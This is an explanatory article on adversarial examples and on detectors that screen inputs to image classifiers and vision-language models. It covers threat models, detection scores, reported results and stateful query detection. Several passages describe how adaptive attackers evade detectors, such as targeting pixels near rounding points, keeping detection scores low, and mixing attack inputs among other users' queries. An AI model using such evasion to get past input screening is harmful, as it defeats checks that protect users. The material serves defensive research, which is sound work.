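# Detecting adversarial examples and verifying AI models before deployment

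## What adversarial examples are and how a system can prevent the failures they cause

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The best-known cases come from image recognition, where a change too faint for a person to notice can make a model misclassify a photograph. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2013. It also occurs with physical objects. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, mentions stop signs that vision systems classified as speed-limit signs and people whom recognition systems misidentified because of their glasses. Engineers can respond by screening inputs, making the model less sensitive to small changes, and checking the model before release.

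### Faults, errors and failures

The vocabulary for this work comes from dependability engineering, which studies whether users can justifiably trust a computing service. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, though many errors never reach the system's output. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error, and it can lie dormant until a particular input, called the activation pattern, makes it active.

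Faults may be internal or external to a system. An external fault harms the system only if an internal fault, called a vulnerability, allows it to. An attack is a malicious external fault.

In a car that uses a model to read road signs, the model's excessive sensitivity to certain image changes is an internal fault, which stays dormant on ordinary photographs. A sticker on a stop sign is an external fault that activates it. If the model then labels the sign "speed limit", that wrong label in the car's software is an error, and if the car drives through the junction as a result, that is a failure. If map data overrides the label and the car stops, the fault was activated and an error occurred, but there was no failure.

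Avizienis and colleagues list four ways of dealing with faults. Prevention keeps faults from entering the system, and tolerance avoids failures while faults are present. Removal reduces their number and severity, and forecasting estimates how many remain and what effects they will have. Verification before release is a form of removal. Developers check the system against stated properties, diagnose any violation, correct it and check again.

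Prevention cannot eliminate every error a machine learning model makes. In *On Misbehaviour and Fault Tolerance in Machine Learning Systems*, an interview study with five software architects, Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues (2021) point out that a model that is right 99% of the time is wrong 1% of the time even if nobody made a design mistake. A more accurate model makes fewer errors but still makes some, so the surrounding system has to tolerate faults too. One design they class as fault tolerance is an input checker, a component that keeps out inputs likely to activate the model's faults.

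That classification shows that the word "prevent" is ambiguous. A detector that rejects adversarial inputs after release prevents a failure but doesn't fix the model's weakness. If a team copies the model into another product without its detector, the vulnerability remains, and an attacker who gets past the detector faces an unimproved model. Published classifications also differ. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) puts adversarial detection under run-time error detection, apart from techniques that make the model itself more robust. The textbook *Engineering AI Systems* (Bass, Lu and colleagues, 2025) puts testing under "Preventing Faults", where the older scheme would call it removal.

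### The formal definition

Let f be a classifier and x an input with correct label y, which f classifies correctly. An input x′ is an adversarial example for x if

d(x, x′) ≤ ε, f(x′) ≠ y, and the correct label of x′ is still y.

Here d is a distance and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Authors often leave the last condition unstated, but without it an attacker could redraw a 3 as a genuine 7 and claim a success. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) handles this by comparing the classifier with a ground truth, a function that assigns every input its true label. Nobody has that function for real photographs, so researchers usually pick an ε small enough to assume the true label doesn't change.

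Most papers use one of two distances. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single feature, such as one pixel. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose a grey image has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. Brightening every pixel by 0.01 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.01 and an L2 distance of 1.0. Changing one pixel by 0.9 gives 0.9 on both measures. An L-infinity budget of 0.01 therefore allows the faint overall change but not the single-pixel change, while an L2 budget of 0.95 does the reverse. Readers can interpret a value of ε only if they also know the distance used and the scale of the features.

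In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued for the L-infinity distance based on the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so they reasoned that a sensible classifier should not change its answer over differences that small. Yet they changed the output of GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of the image encoding.

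### Why small changes add up

In a linear model, small changes to many features can add up to a different classification. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the products to get a score; a positive score means class A and a negative one class B. Suppose it has 1,000 features, every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and an attacker can change each feature by at most 0.01. She raises every feature with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every feature with a negative weight by the same amount, so each product grows by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Across 1,000 features, the score rises by 1.0. An input that scored −0.5 now scores +0.5 and moves from class B to class A.

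Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If a coin toss decides the direction of each shift, the score moves by zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. An attacker who chooses the directions moves the score by roughly thirty times that standard deviation, so a model can handle noise well and still fail against an attack.

In general, the score moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of features. Goodfellow and colleagues stress that this product grows with n while the L-infinity distance stays at ε. The same thing happens under the L2 distance. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* gives the change needed to cross the boundary as just over the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector. That length is about 3.16 in the example, so an input with a score of −0.5 is only 0.16 from the boundary.

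Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten 3s and 7s with logistic regression, a linear model that converts its score into a probability. The model's error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on images altered with ε = 0.25, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. People can still read digits altered by that much.

Deep networks are not linear, but the same method works on them. In the fast gradient sign method, the attacker computes how the model's loss, its measure of error, changes with each feature, keeps only the sign of that change, and shifts the feature by ε in that direction. At ε = 0.25, a maxout network, a type of deep network, misclassified 89.4% of the altered handwritten digits. Goodfellow and colleagues took such results as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear.

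Later evidence counts against the linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how networks behave along the line from a clean input to its adversarial counterpart. If the linear explanation were right, both ends would lie in the same linear region, but they did not, and the line crossed more regions in the adversarial direction than in a random one. A survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), found no consensus on the cause of adversarial examples. The linear calculation shows that a large number of features is enough to produce them, but it probably does not explain all of those in deep networks.

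### Writing a threat model

Whether a defence works depends on what the attacker can do. A threat model is a description of this, written before any testing, and it covers at least four things. The right-hand column below gives an invented example of a black-box attack on a service that blocks prohibited images.

| Entry | Question | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What can the attacker inspect? | Only the final decision; no access to the model's weights or the detector |
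| Budget | What may the attacker change, and by how much? | Any pixel, by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 (L-infinity) |
| Queries | How many inputs can the attacker send? | 1,000 per account per day |
| Goal | What counts as success? | The service accepts a prohibited image |

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its defences, while in a black-box attack she can only send inputs and observe outputs. An attacker may want to cause any mistake (an untargeted attack) or a specific one (a targeted attack). As *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) notes, a random misidentification doesn't help someone who wants to enter a secure building by fooling a face-recognition system, because the system has to mistake the intruder for a person with access.

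Query limits matter because attackers usually need several attempts. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined deployed systems with millions of users, to which they had full access. Even attackers who knew the software and the model's parameters thoroughly seldom succeeded on the first attempt. A system that stops answering after several suspicious inputs makes further attempts harder.

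The threat model should also state whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker commits to a fixed method, its outputs form a stable population that a defender can learn to recognise statistically. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that no such population exists once the attacker's method depends on the defender's model. A detector therefore has to be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat the whole system, including the detector.

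The budget is the entry that is most often unrealistic. A sticker that covers 400 pixels of the same 10,000-pixel image and changes each by 0.5 has an L-infinity distance of 0.5, fifty times that of the faint overall change, and an L2 distance of 10, ten times that of the faint change. Raising the L-infinity budget to 0.5 to allow the sticker does not help, because the attacker could then turn any image into uniform mid-grey, which no classifier can label correctly.

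Text is hard to treat this way for another reason. The number of altered words doesn't measure how much the meaning has changed. "Cancel my subscription" and "please stop billing me from next month" make much the same request with almost no words in common, while inserting a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by what they must preserve. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match must keep the fight watchable, but can crop the picture or film a television screen because the viewers are on the streamer's side and do not mind. A malware writer must keep the program working, but need not care how it looks. In other settings, the attacker can submit any input. Gilmer and colleagues therefore prefer to define an adversarial example broadly, as any input designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it is close to a clean original.

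Evtimov and colleagues reached a similar view by considering deployed products. They argue that most relevant attackers either cannot make tiny pixel changes or have no reason to limit themselves to such changes. They cite an attack that projected false stop signs, pedestrians and lane markings onto a road, which made an autonomous vehicle stop or leave its lane. Researchers still use small-distance budgets because they define an exact set of inputs that engineers can search or prove something about. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. High robust accuracy is good evidence that a model resists attacks within the budget, but weak evidence that it resists attacks that use stickers.

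### The error rates of a detector

A detector gives each input a score and rejects the input if the score passes a threshold. Three rates describe how well this works.

- The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector wrongly rejects.
- The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that it rejects.
- The bypass rate is the share of adversarial inputs that fool the model and also get past the detector.

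Suppose a tester sends 20,000 clean inputs and the detector rejects 200 of them, a false-positive rate of 1%. The tester then sends 1,000 adversarial inputs, including some that would not fool the model. The detector rejects 900, a true-positive rate of 90%. The model misclassifies 60 of the 100 that the detector accepts, so the bypass rate is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. The bypass rate comes closest to what the system's owner cares about, because it counts only the adversarial inputs that cause a failure.

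None of these figures means much alone. For example, a detector that rejects every input has a true-positive rate of 100% but is useless. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 6% chance of success, an attacker who makes fifty attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Dependability engineers have long had names for these problems. Avizienis and colleagues call a detection mechanism's two kinds of error false alarms and unsignalled failures, and they call the effectiveness of a fault-tolerance technique its coverage. Coverage can fall short because the mechanism misses faults it was supposed to catch, or because the faults that occur in operation differ from those the designers assumed. A detector tuned on faint pixel changes has the second problem when an attacker uses a sticker instead, and its measured true-positive rate does not reflect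 this.

### One input through the pipeline

Much of the defence against the stop sign with the sticker takes place before any camera photographs it. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the machine learning lifecycle into data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. During model learning, developers can train on altered images so that small changes affect the output less. During verification, they measure performance on data kept separate from the training set, and they may also try to prove formally that the model has certain properties. If the model misses a requirement, they gather more data or train it further. These steps reduce the chance that the car's photograph of the sign will trigger a fault, to the extent that the tests and properties covered images like it. They don't examine the photograph itself,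 which the car takes later.

After release, the detector screens the camera frame first. If it rejects the frame, the car needs something else to act on, such as map data or a cautious default. If it accepts the frame, robust processing begins. An optional step cleans the image, and then the model, with its reduced sensitivity, may label it correctly despite the sticker.

If the label is still wrong, the software around the model is the last chance to prevent a failure. It can compare successive video frames, because Evtimov and colleagues observed that physical adversarial objects tend to affect a model only intermittently in video. It can also enforce fixed limits on the output. Myllyaho and colleagues describe an electric vehicle whose software caps speed and steering angle regardless of what the learned controller outputs.

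Adding layers of defense does not guarantee more protection. In the deployed systems that Evtimov and colleagues studied, vulnerabilities often arose in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. When one model let an invalid input through, later models received data they were not built to handle.

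## Building a detector for single inputs

Engineers build most detectors in the same way. They choose a signal, a measurable property they expect to differ between clean and adversarial inputs, and write a formula that turns it into one score per input. They then compute the score for a set of clean inputs not used in any earlier work, and set the rejection threshold so that few of these inputs score above it. Detectors differ mainly in the signal, and each signal depends on an assumption about what attacks do to an input or to the model's internal calculations.

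### Setting the threshold

The engineer sets the threshold τ at the (1 − α) quantile of the clean scores, where α is the false-positive rate she will accept. With 1,000 held-out images and α = 2%, she places τ just below the twentieth highest score, so the detector rejects 20 of the 1,000. She needs no adversarial inputs for this step, which helps because she doesn't know what attackers will send. She uses adversarial inputs afterwards to measure the true-positive rate at that threshold.

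The held-out set has to be large. If two images out of 100 score above the threshold, the real false-positive rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 7%. If 200 out of 10,000 do, it probably lies between 1.7% and 2.3%. The set also has to resemble the inputs the system will receive, because a threshold chosen on one population can give a different false-positive rate on another.

Researchers often summarise a detector by the area under its ROC curve (AUC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector can have a high AUC and still reject too many clean inputs. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a detector with an AUC of 0.966 that rejected 26% of clean inputs at the threshold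 needed to catch 95% of adversarial ones.

### Output confidence and energy

The simplest signal is the model's confidence in its answer. The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits z₁, …, z_C into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The score is 1 minus the largest probability the model assigns to any class. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed using the largest probability in 2017 as a baseline for detecting misclassified and unfamiliar inputs. The score works against attacks only if adversarial examples tend to lie just over the boundary between two classes, where the model is unsure.

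Softmax depends only on the differences between logits and discards their overall size. The energy score keeps it:

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(z_j).

Logits of (10, 8) and (2, 0) both give a largest probability of 0.88, but their energies are −10.1 and −2.1. Higher energy counts as more suspicious, on the assumption that a model produces large logits only for inputs that resemble its training data.

An attacker who keeps changing an input after it crosses the decision boundary can often make the model very confident in the wrong class, with large logits. Ordinary attacks may do this even if the attacker doesn't know about the detector. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested a confidence-based method called MCM on CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into a shared space and classifies an image by finding the closest caption. Against an attacker who did not know about MCM, its AUC was 0.96 on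 one set of images and 0.41 on another. A value below 0.5 means the model was usually more confident about the adversarial images than about the clean ones.

### Distance from clean data

Before a network produces an answer, it turns the input into a vector of internal values, called an embedding. Distance-based detectors rely on the assumption that an attack moves the embedding out of the region where the embeddings of clean inputs lie, even if the image has barely changed.

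The most direct score is the average distance to the k nearest clean embeddings. A related one, kernel density, estimates how crowded the clean data are around the point, and a low density is suspicious. The Mahalanobis distance also takes account of the directions in which clean data vary:

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where z is the embedding under test, μ is the mean of the clean embeddings and Σ is their covariance matrix. Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A shift of 5 in the first feature gives a distance of 0.5, while the same shift in the second gives 5. A short move therefore stands out if clean inputs rarely vary in that direction. Kimin Lee and colleagues applied this distance to adversarial examples in 2018.

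Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which Xingjun Ma and colleagues applied in the same year, depends on the pattern of the distances and not on their size. If r₁, …, r_k are the distances to the k nearest clean embeddings and r_max is the largest of them,

LID(z) = −1 / [(1/k) Σ_j log(r_j / r_max)].

LID is 1.7 for neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 12.5 for neighbours at distances 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4. An embedding inside a cluster of clean data has some neighbours much closer than others, so its LID is low. Outside the cluster, the nearest clean points are all about equally far away, so LID is high.

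GeoDetect applies these older scores to vision-language models, which process images together with text. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues compared each input with a random batch of 64 or 128 clean embeddings. They fitted their thresholds on 80% of a mixed set of clean and adversarial examples and tested on the rest, so their calibration used adversarial data, unlike the procedure above. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 8/255, and those that also targeted the text changed one token (a word or part of a word). On one version of CLIP, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUC of at least 0.996 on each of five image classification datasets. At the threshold that caught 95% of attacks, it rejected at most 1.6% of clean images.

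One attack was much harder to detect. It targeted the merged embedding in ALBEF, a model that combines its image and text embeddings in a further network. On ImageNet photographs, the AUC was 0.52 for the nearest-neighbour score and 0.81 for the Mahalanobis distance. Both scores used only the image embedding, which an attack on a later stage may barely change.

None of these attackers knew about the detector. The attacks also worked by moving the embedding away from its original position, which is what a distance score measures. The mathematical argument for GeoDetect has the same limitation, because it models an attacker who tries to make adversarial embeddings differ from clean ones as much as possible. An attacker trying to avoid detection would keep that difference small.

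Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested that case too. Their adaptive attacker knew the model and the detector, and tried to fool the model while keeping the detection score low. The attacker lacked only the specific batch of clean images that the final test used for comparison. The model's task was to match photographs with captions from two collections, Flickr30k and COCO. The table gives the AUC for attacks on the image alone.

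| Model and collection | Score | Attacker unaware of detector | Attacker aware of detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF, Flickr30k | Nearest neighbours | 0.998 | 0.514 |
| CLIP (transformer version), Flickr30k | Nearest neighbours | 1.000 | 0.612 |
| CLIP (transformer version), Flickr30k | LID | 0.994 | 0.316 |
| CLIP (transformer version), COCO | LID | 1.000 | 0.838 |
| ALBEF, COCO | LID | 0.918 | 0.899 |

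The paper calls the detector robust on this evidence, but an AUC of 0.514 is hardly better than guessing. LID still performed well on COCO, though even those figures may be too high. In the attack on ALBEF's merged embedding with Flickr30k, LID's AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.90 once the attacker knew about the detector. Knowing about the detector shouldn't make an attacker less effective, because the attacker can still use the plain attack. Either the adaptive attack was poorly tuned or the rise came from different settings, since the second test on ALBEF used a reference batch of 32 instead of 64.

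### Disagreement after simplifying the input

Feature squeezing, which Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi published in 2018, compares the model's outputs on two versions of the same input. The detector makes a simplified copy of the image, for instance by reducing the number of brightness levels or by smoothing neighbouring pixels, and runs the model on both versions. If g(x) is the list of class probabilities for the input and q(x) is the simplified copy, the score is the L1 distance between the two outputs:

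s(x) = ‖g(x) − g(q(x))‖₁.

The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the model's output probabilities for the original and simplified inputs. It is 0 if the two outputs agree completely and 2 if they put all their probability on different classes. A detector that simplifies the input in several ways can use the largest score.

Suppose the model's output is (0.90, 0.10) for a photograph and (0.30, 0.70) for the squeezed copy. The score is |0.90 − 0.30| + |0.10 − 0.70| = 1.2, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 rejects the photograph. If the output for the squeezed copy had been (0.85, 0.15), the score would have been 0.1 and the detector would have accepted the photograph.

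The method relies on squeezing to preserve the coarse features that make clean images recognisable and remove the fine detail that contains the attacker's changes. For example, an extreme squeezer might round every pixel to 0 or 1. If an attacker raises a pixel from 0.10 to 0.13, the squeezed pixel stays the same, because both values round to 0. But if she raises a pixel from 0.49 to 0.52, rounding turns a change of 0.03 into a change of 1.

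An attacker who knows the squeezer can therefore focus on pixels near the rounding point and try to fool the model on both versions of the image. If the outputs are (0.20, 0.80) and (0.25, 0.75), the score is only 0.1, and the detector accepts the image even though the model is wrong on both.

### Reconstruction error and sparse features

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. Engineers can train one on clean data and use the difference between the input x and the rebuilt version A(x) as the score:

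s(x) = ‖x − A(x)‖².

An autoencoder's reconstruction error can reveal adversarial inputs if the autoencoder rebuilds clean inputs well and adversarial ones badly. Small changes are hard to detect this way. A change of 0.03 in every pixel amounts on its own to a mean squared error of only 0.0009. If the autoencoder is typically wrong by 0.1 per pixel, clean images already have an error of about 0.01, and the normal variation in error between plain and detailed images can easily hide the attack.

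In MirrorCheck, a 2024 design by Fares and colleagues, the vision-language model captions the input image, an image generator draws a picture from the caption, and the detector compares the embeddings of the picture and the original. If an attack has made the model describe a dog as a lorry, the generator draws a lorry and the two embeddings should differ.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) reports that reconstruction error hardly differed between clean and adversarial images. The paper's detector, SAEgis, uses the autoencoder's internal features instead. A sparse autoencoder represents a model's internal values using a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The one in SAEgis has 32,768 features, of which at most 64 can be active at once, and was attached to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open vision-language model.

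The model represents an image as a series of tokens, each of which roughly corresponds to a patch of the picture. To find the features that respond to attacks, the developers gave each feature a score on each image:

score = highest activation on any token × log(1 + number of tokens on which the feature is active).

They averaged this score over 100 adversarial images and over 800 clean ones, and kept the 256 features with the largest difference. To screen a new image, the detector counts how many of these features are active on each token and averages the counts over all tokens. The threshold is the 98% quantile of that average on another 100 clean images, which is a small set for a target false positive rate of 2%.

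The tests used two collections of everyday images, one collection of medical images, and three published attacks. The best version of SAEgis averaged the counts from three layers of the model. When the calibration and test images came from the same collection, it caught 97% of the adversarial images and wrongly rejected about 2% of the clean ones.

Combining layers helped most when the test attack differed from the one used to choose the detector's features. The developers chose features using an older attack, SSA-CWA, and tested on a newer one, M-Attack. On one collection of everyday images, a detector using only the layer that passes visual information to the language model caught 35% of the adversarial images. A detector using the first vision layer caught 91%, and one using all three layers caught 99%.

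The attackers in these tests did not know about the detector, so the results don't show how it would perform against someone who tried to keep the 256 features inactive. The developers also chose the layers and the number of features by testing them on one of the data and attack combinations in the final results, so the figure for that combination may slightly overstate the detector's performance.

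### A separately trained detector network

Engineers can also let a second network learn the signal from examples. They generate adversarial examples against the protected model and train the detector to output a probability D that an input is adversarial. For a clean input x and its altered version x′, the training loss is

L = −log(1 − D(x)) − log D(x′).

The loss is small when D is close to 0 for the clean input and close to 1 for the altered one. The risk is that later attacks will not resemble those in the training set. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detectors, including some of this kind. If a detector reads the protected model's internal values, a team that replaces the model may also have to train a new detector.

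*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector that takes internal values from four stages of an image classifier and compresses each set into a vector of 128 numbers. The detector measures how similar the four vectors are to one another. A small network then passes information between similar vectors and produces the final probability.

When a new classifier replaces the old one, they leave this small network unchanged and train only the parts that connect it to the new classifier. At each stage, the system runs the old classifier on the same input and uses its vector, v_old, to correct the new one:

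v = v_new + 0.1 × tanh(R(v_new, v_old)).

Here R is another small trained network. Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the correction changes each number in the vector by at most 0.1.

The tests covered three collections of small images and three changes of classifier. In the final evaluation, every attacker knew the detector and could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The attackers maximised the classifier's loss minus the detector's loss for the label "clean", which rewarded changes that fooled both.

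The transferred detector had an average AUC of 0.877, while a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier had 0.840. Reusing the old detector without adapting it gave 0.299, which means clean inputs usually scored higher than adversarial ones. Transfer helped most on photographs of street numbers, at 0.938 against 0.819. With 1% of the training data, starting from scratch was slightly better, at 0.789 against 0.764.

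These figures are far below GeoDetect's near-perfect scores against unaware attackers, but they come from a much harder test and are a better guide to performance under attack. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the transferred detector still classified only 71% of inputs correctly. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not calibrate that threshold to a chosen false-positive rate, so a team would need to do so before using the detector. Their attacks gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector in every experiment, and a different balance might have worked better for the attacker.

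### Statistical tests on batches

One input may provide too little evidence for a decision. A batch test compares a group of recent inputs with a reference set of clean ones and flags the whole group if the difference is larger than chance would explain. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues studied statistical detection of this kind in 2017. The usual measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

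Here x and x′ are clean inputs, y and y′ come from the batch, k measures similarity, and E is the average. MMD is close to zero when inputs from different groups are as similar as inputs from the same group.

A permutation test sets the threshold. The program mixes the two groups, splits them at random into groups of the original sizes and calculates the measure again. It repeats this, say, 100 times. If the batch is clean, the real split is no different from a random one, so its measure will exceed 95% of the shuffled values only about 5% of the time, which is the false-positive rate per batch.

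Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *USAD* that MMD mainly picks up shifts in the average embedding and needs large batches to detect attacks that change other things. They replace it with two measures. One, the variance discrepancy, compares how widely the clean inputs and the batch are spread. With their similarity measure, the spread V of a group is 1 minus the average similarity between its members, and the discrepancy is (V_clean − V_batch)². If the average similarity is 0.6 among the clean inputs and 0.3 in the batch, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.7 and the discrepancy is 0.09.

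The other measure is based on how an input's embedding changes when noise is added to the input. Many adversarial examples lie close to a class boundary, so Zhou and colleagues expected noise to change their embeddings more. The program makes 200 copies of each input, adds faint random noise to each copy, calculates the covariance matrix of the resulting embeddings and applies the MMD formula to these matrices. USAD combines the two measures, using weights that account for any overlap between them.

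Most of the tests used standard image sets and classifiers. Attacks on a ResNet-18 classifier of small photographs used projected gradient descent, which repeats the fast gradient sign step and keeps the result within the budget, here 4/255 per pixel. USAD flagged every batch of ten adversarial images when the attackers did not know about the detector, and 82% of batches when they knew about it and tried to keep its measure low. The variance discrepancy alone flagged 100% in the first case and 19% in the second. With batches of 20, USAD flagged 99.8% even when the attackers knew about it.

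This result against an aware attacker is better than GeoDetect's, but the attacks were short. Zhou and colleagues limited their iterative attacks to five steps, while three of the four attacks on GraphRectify ran for 20 to 100 steps. Longer attacks would probably lower the detection rate. USAD also missed very small changes more often. With a budget of 1/255 and an unaware attacker, it flagged only 30% of batches of 50 images made with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

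Clean inputs in the same batch weaken the signal. USAD flagged 90% of 50-image batches when 20 of the images were adversarial, but 35% when ten were. An attacker who sends a few inputs among many from other users may therefore escape detection, which is one reason to keep a separate query history for each account.

A flagged batch also doesn't show which inputs to reject. Zhou and colleagues suggest ranking the inputs by how much each contributed to the result, but their guarantee on false alarms applies only to the batch as a whole.

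### Delay and false alarms on unusual inputs

The signals differ a great deal in how much computation they need and in which clean inputs they are likely to reject.

| Signal | Extra work | Clean inputs at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence or energy | Almost none, since the model has already computed the logits | Blurred, badly lit or ambiguous images |
| Distance from clean data | Comparisons with stored embeddings, at several layers for LID | Rare objects and images from a new camera |
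| Feature squeezing | One more run of the model for each simplified copy | Images whose class depends on small print or fine texture |
| Reconstruction error | One run of the autoencoder; MirrorCheck needs a caption and a generated image | Complicated images and subjects missing from the training data |
| Trained detector | One run of the detector; GraphRectify also runs the old classifier | Any kind of input missing from the training data |
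| Batch test | Waiting for the batch to fill; USAD also runs 200 noisy copies of each input | A run of similar but unusual inputs, such as the first night-time images |

A service with spare processors can run a squeezed copy alongside the original, which doubles the computation but adds little delay. USAD's 200 copies per input are harder to run in parallel, because a batch of ten inputs needs 2,000 extra runs of the model. Waiting for a batch to fill can add even more delay. If a service receives one image a minute, the first image in a batch of ten waits nine minutes for the last, which might be acceptable for checking uploads to a photo library but not for reading road signs.

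Every signal in the table can raise false alarms on unusual clean inputs, because the scores mostly measure how unfamiliar an input is. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their test may flag harmless changes in the incoming data. They found that batches with one such change were easy to tell apart from adversarial batches, but the test itself only establishes that two groups differ.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* set SAEgis's threshold for a 2% false-positive rate on one collection of images and then tested it on another. The false-positive rates on the second collection can be calculated from the reported precision (the share of rejected images that really were adversarial), and some were far above 2%. After calibration on medical images, the three-layer version wrongly rejected about 22 of 100 clean everyday images in one test.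 A single-layer version calibrated on everyday images rejected about 41 of 100 clean medical ones. A simpler detector, which compared each embedding with the average clean and adversarial embeddings, rejected every clean image in one case.

The threshold can also be too high. In some of the tests, clean images from the new collection activated fewer of the suspicious features than the calibration images had. Adversarial images scored lower as well, so the detector missed many of them.

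Recalibrating on clean data from the deployment setting corrects a threshold that is too high or too low. It cannot help if the scores of clean and adversarial inputs overlap, as they did when the single-layer version of SAEgis was tested on an attack it had not been built for. With such overlap, raising the threshold lets more attacks through, and lowering it rejects more clean inputs.

An overall false-positive rate can also hide a high rate for one group. If one image in twenty comes from a night-time camera, a detector that wrongly rejects 1% of daytime images and 21% of night-time images has an overall rate of 2%. Engineers can find such gaps before release by measuring the rate separately for each camera, time of day and type of subject they expect in use.

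## Detecting an attack from a series of queries

Stateful detection records past queries and looks for signs that someone is using them to build an adversarial example. A detector that scores each input alone doesn't use this history. Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced stateful detection in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). A stateful detector compares queries with one another, whereas the batch tests described above compare a group of inputs with clean data.

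### Why attack queries resemble one another

A black-box attacker cannot compute how the model's loss changes with each pixel, so she has to estimate it from the outputs. If the service returns class probabilities, she can send an image, send a copy with faint noise added, and compare the results. Suppose the probability of "stop sign" falls from 0.620 to 0.618. She now knows that this noise helps slightly, but a small colour image has 3,072 pixel values that she could change. She therefore sends many noisy copies, combines the results to estimate which changes help, adjusts the image slightly, and repeats.

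If the service returns only a label, an attacker learns almost nothing from making a faint change to an ordinary image, because the label usually stays the same. She first has to find an image on the border between two classes, where faint changes do alter the label, and then send many variations of it. Either way, successive queries are similar to each other.

In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) measured the distance between consecutive queries in eight attacks on a classifier of ImageNet photographs. The queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than randomly chosen pairs of clean images. Against an undefended classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the attacks needed an average of about 1,000 to 67,000 queries, depending on the attack.

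### How Blacklight compares queries

Comparing whole images is too slow for a busy service. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet photograph with a million others. Their detector, Blacklight, instead compares short fingerprints, which it produces and checks in four steps.

1. **Quantise the input.** Blacklight replaces each pixel value x, on a scale from 0 to 255, with ⌊((x + salt) mod 255) / 50⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Without the salt, 112 and 118 both become 2, so the difference disappears. The salt is a secret random number for each pixel, which prevents an attacker from knowing which values lie near a rounding point.
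2. **Hash overlapping segments.** It writes the pixel values in one long row and takes values 1 to 20, then 2 to 21, and so on. A CIFAR-10 image gives 3,053 segments. A one-way hash function turns each segment into a number that looks random and that nobody can feasibly turn back into pixels.
3. **Keep a fingerprint.** Blacklight keeps only the 50 largest hashes. Identical segments always produce identical hashes, so two nearly identical images keep nearly the same 50.
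4. **Count matches.** It rejects the query if any stored fingerprint shares more than 25 of those hashes. An index of hashes finds the candidates, so the search takes about as long with a million stored queries as with a few thousand.

If one pixel value changes enough to survive quantisation, at most 20 of the 3,053 hashes change. The fingerprint then loses a third of a hash on average.

The invented example below uses fingerprints of five hashes and rejects a query that shares more than two with an earlier one.

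| Query | Fingerprint | Most matches with one earlier query | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Street | 96, 88, 71, 64, 52 | None to compare | Accept |
| 2. Dog | 97, 90, 83, 66, 58 | 0 | Accept |
| 3. Cat | 95, 88, 79, 61, 57 | 1, with the street | Accept |
| 4. Same dog, faint noise | 97, 90, 83, 63, 58 | 4, with the first dog | Reject |

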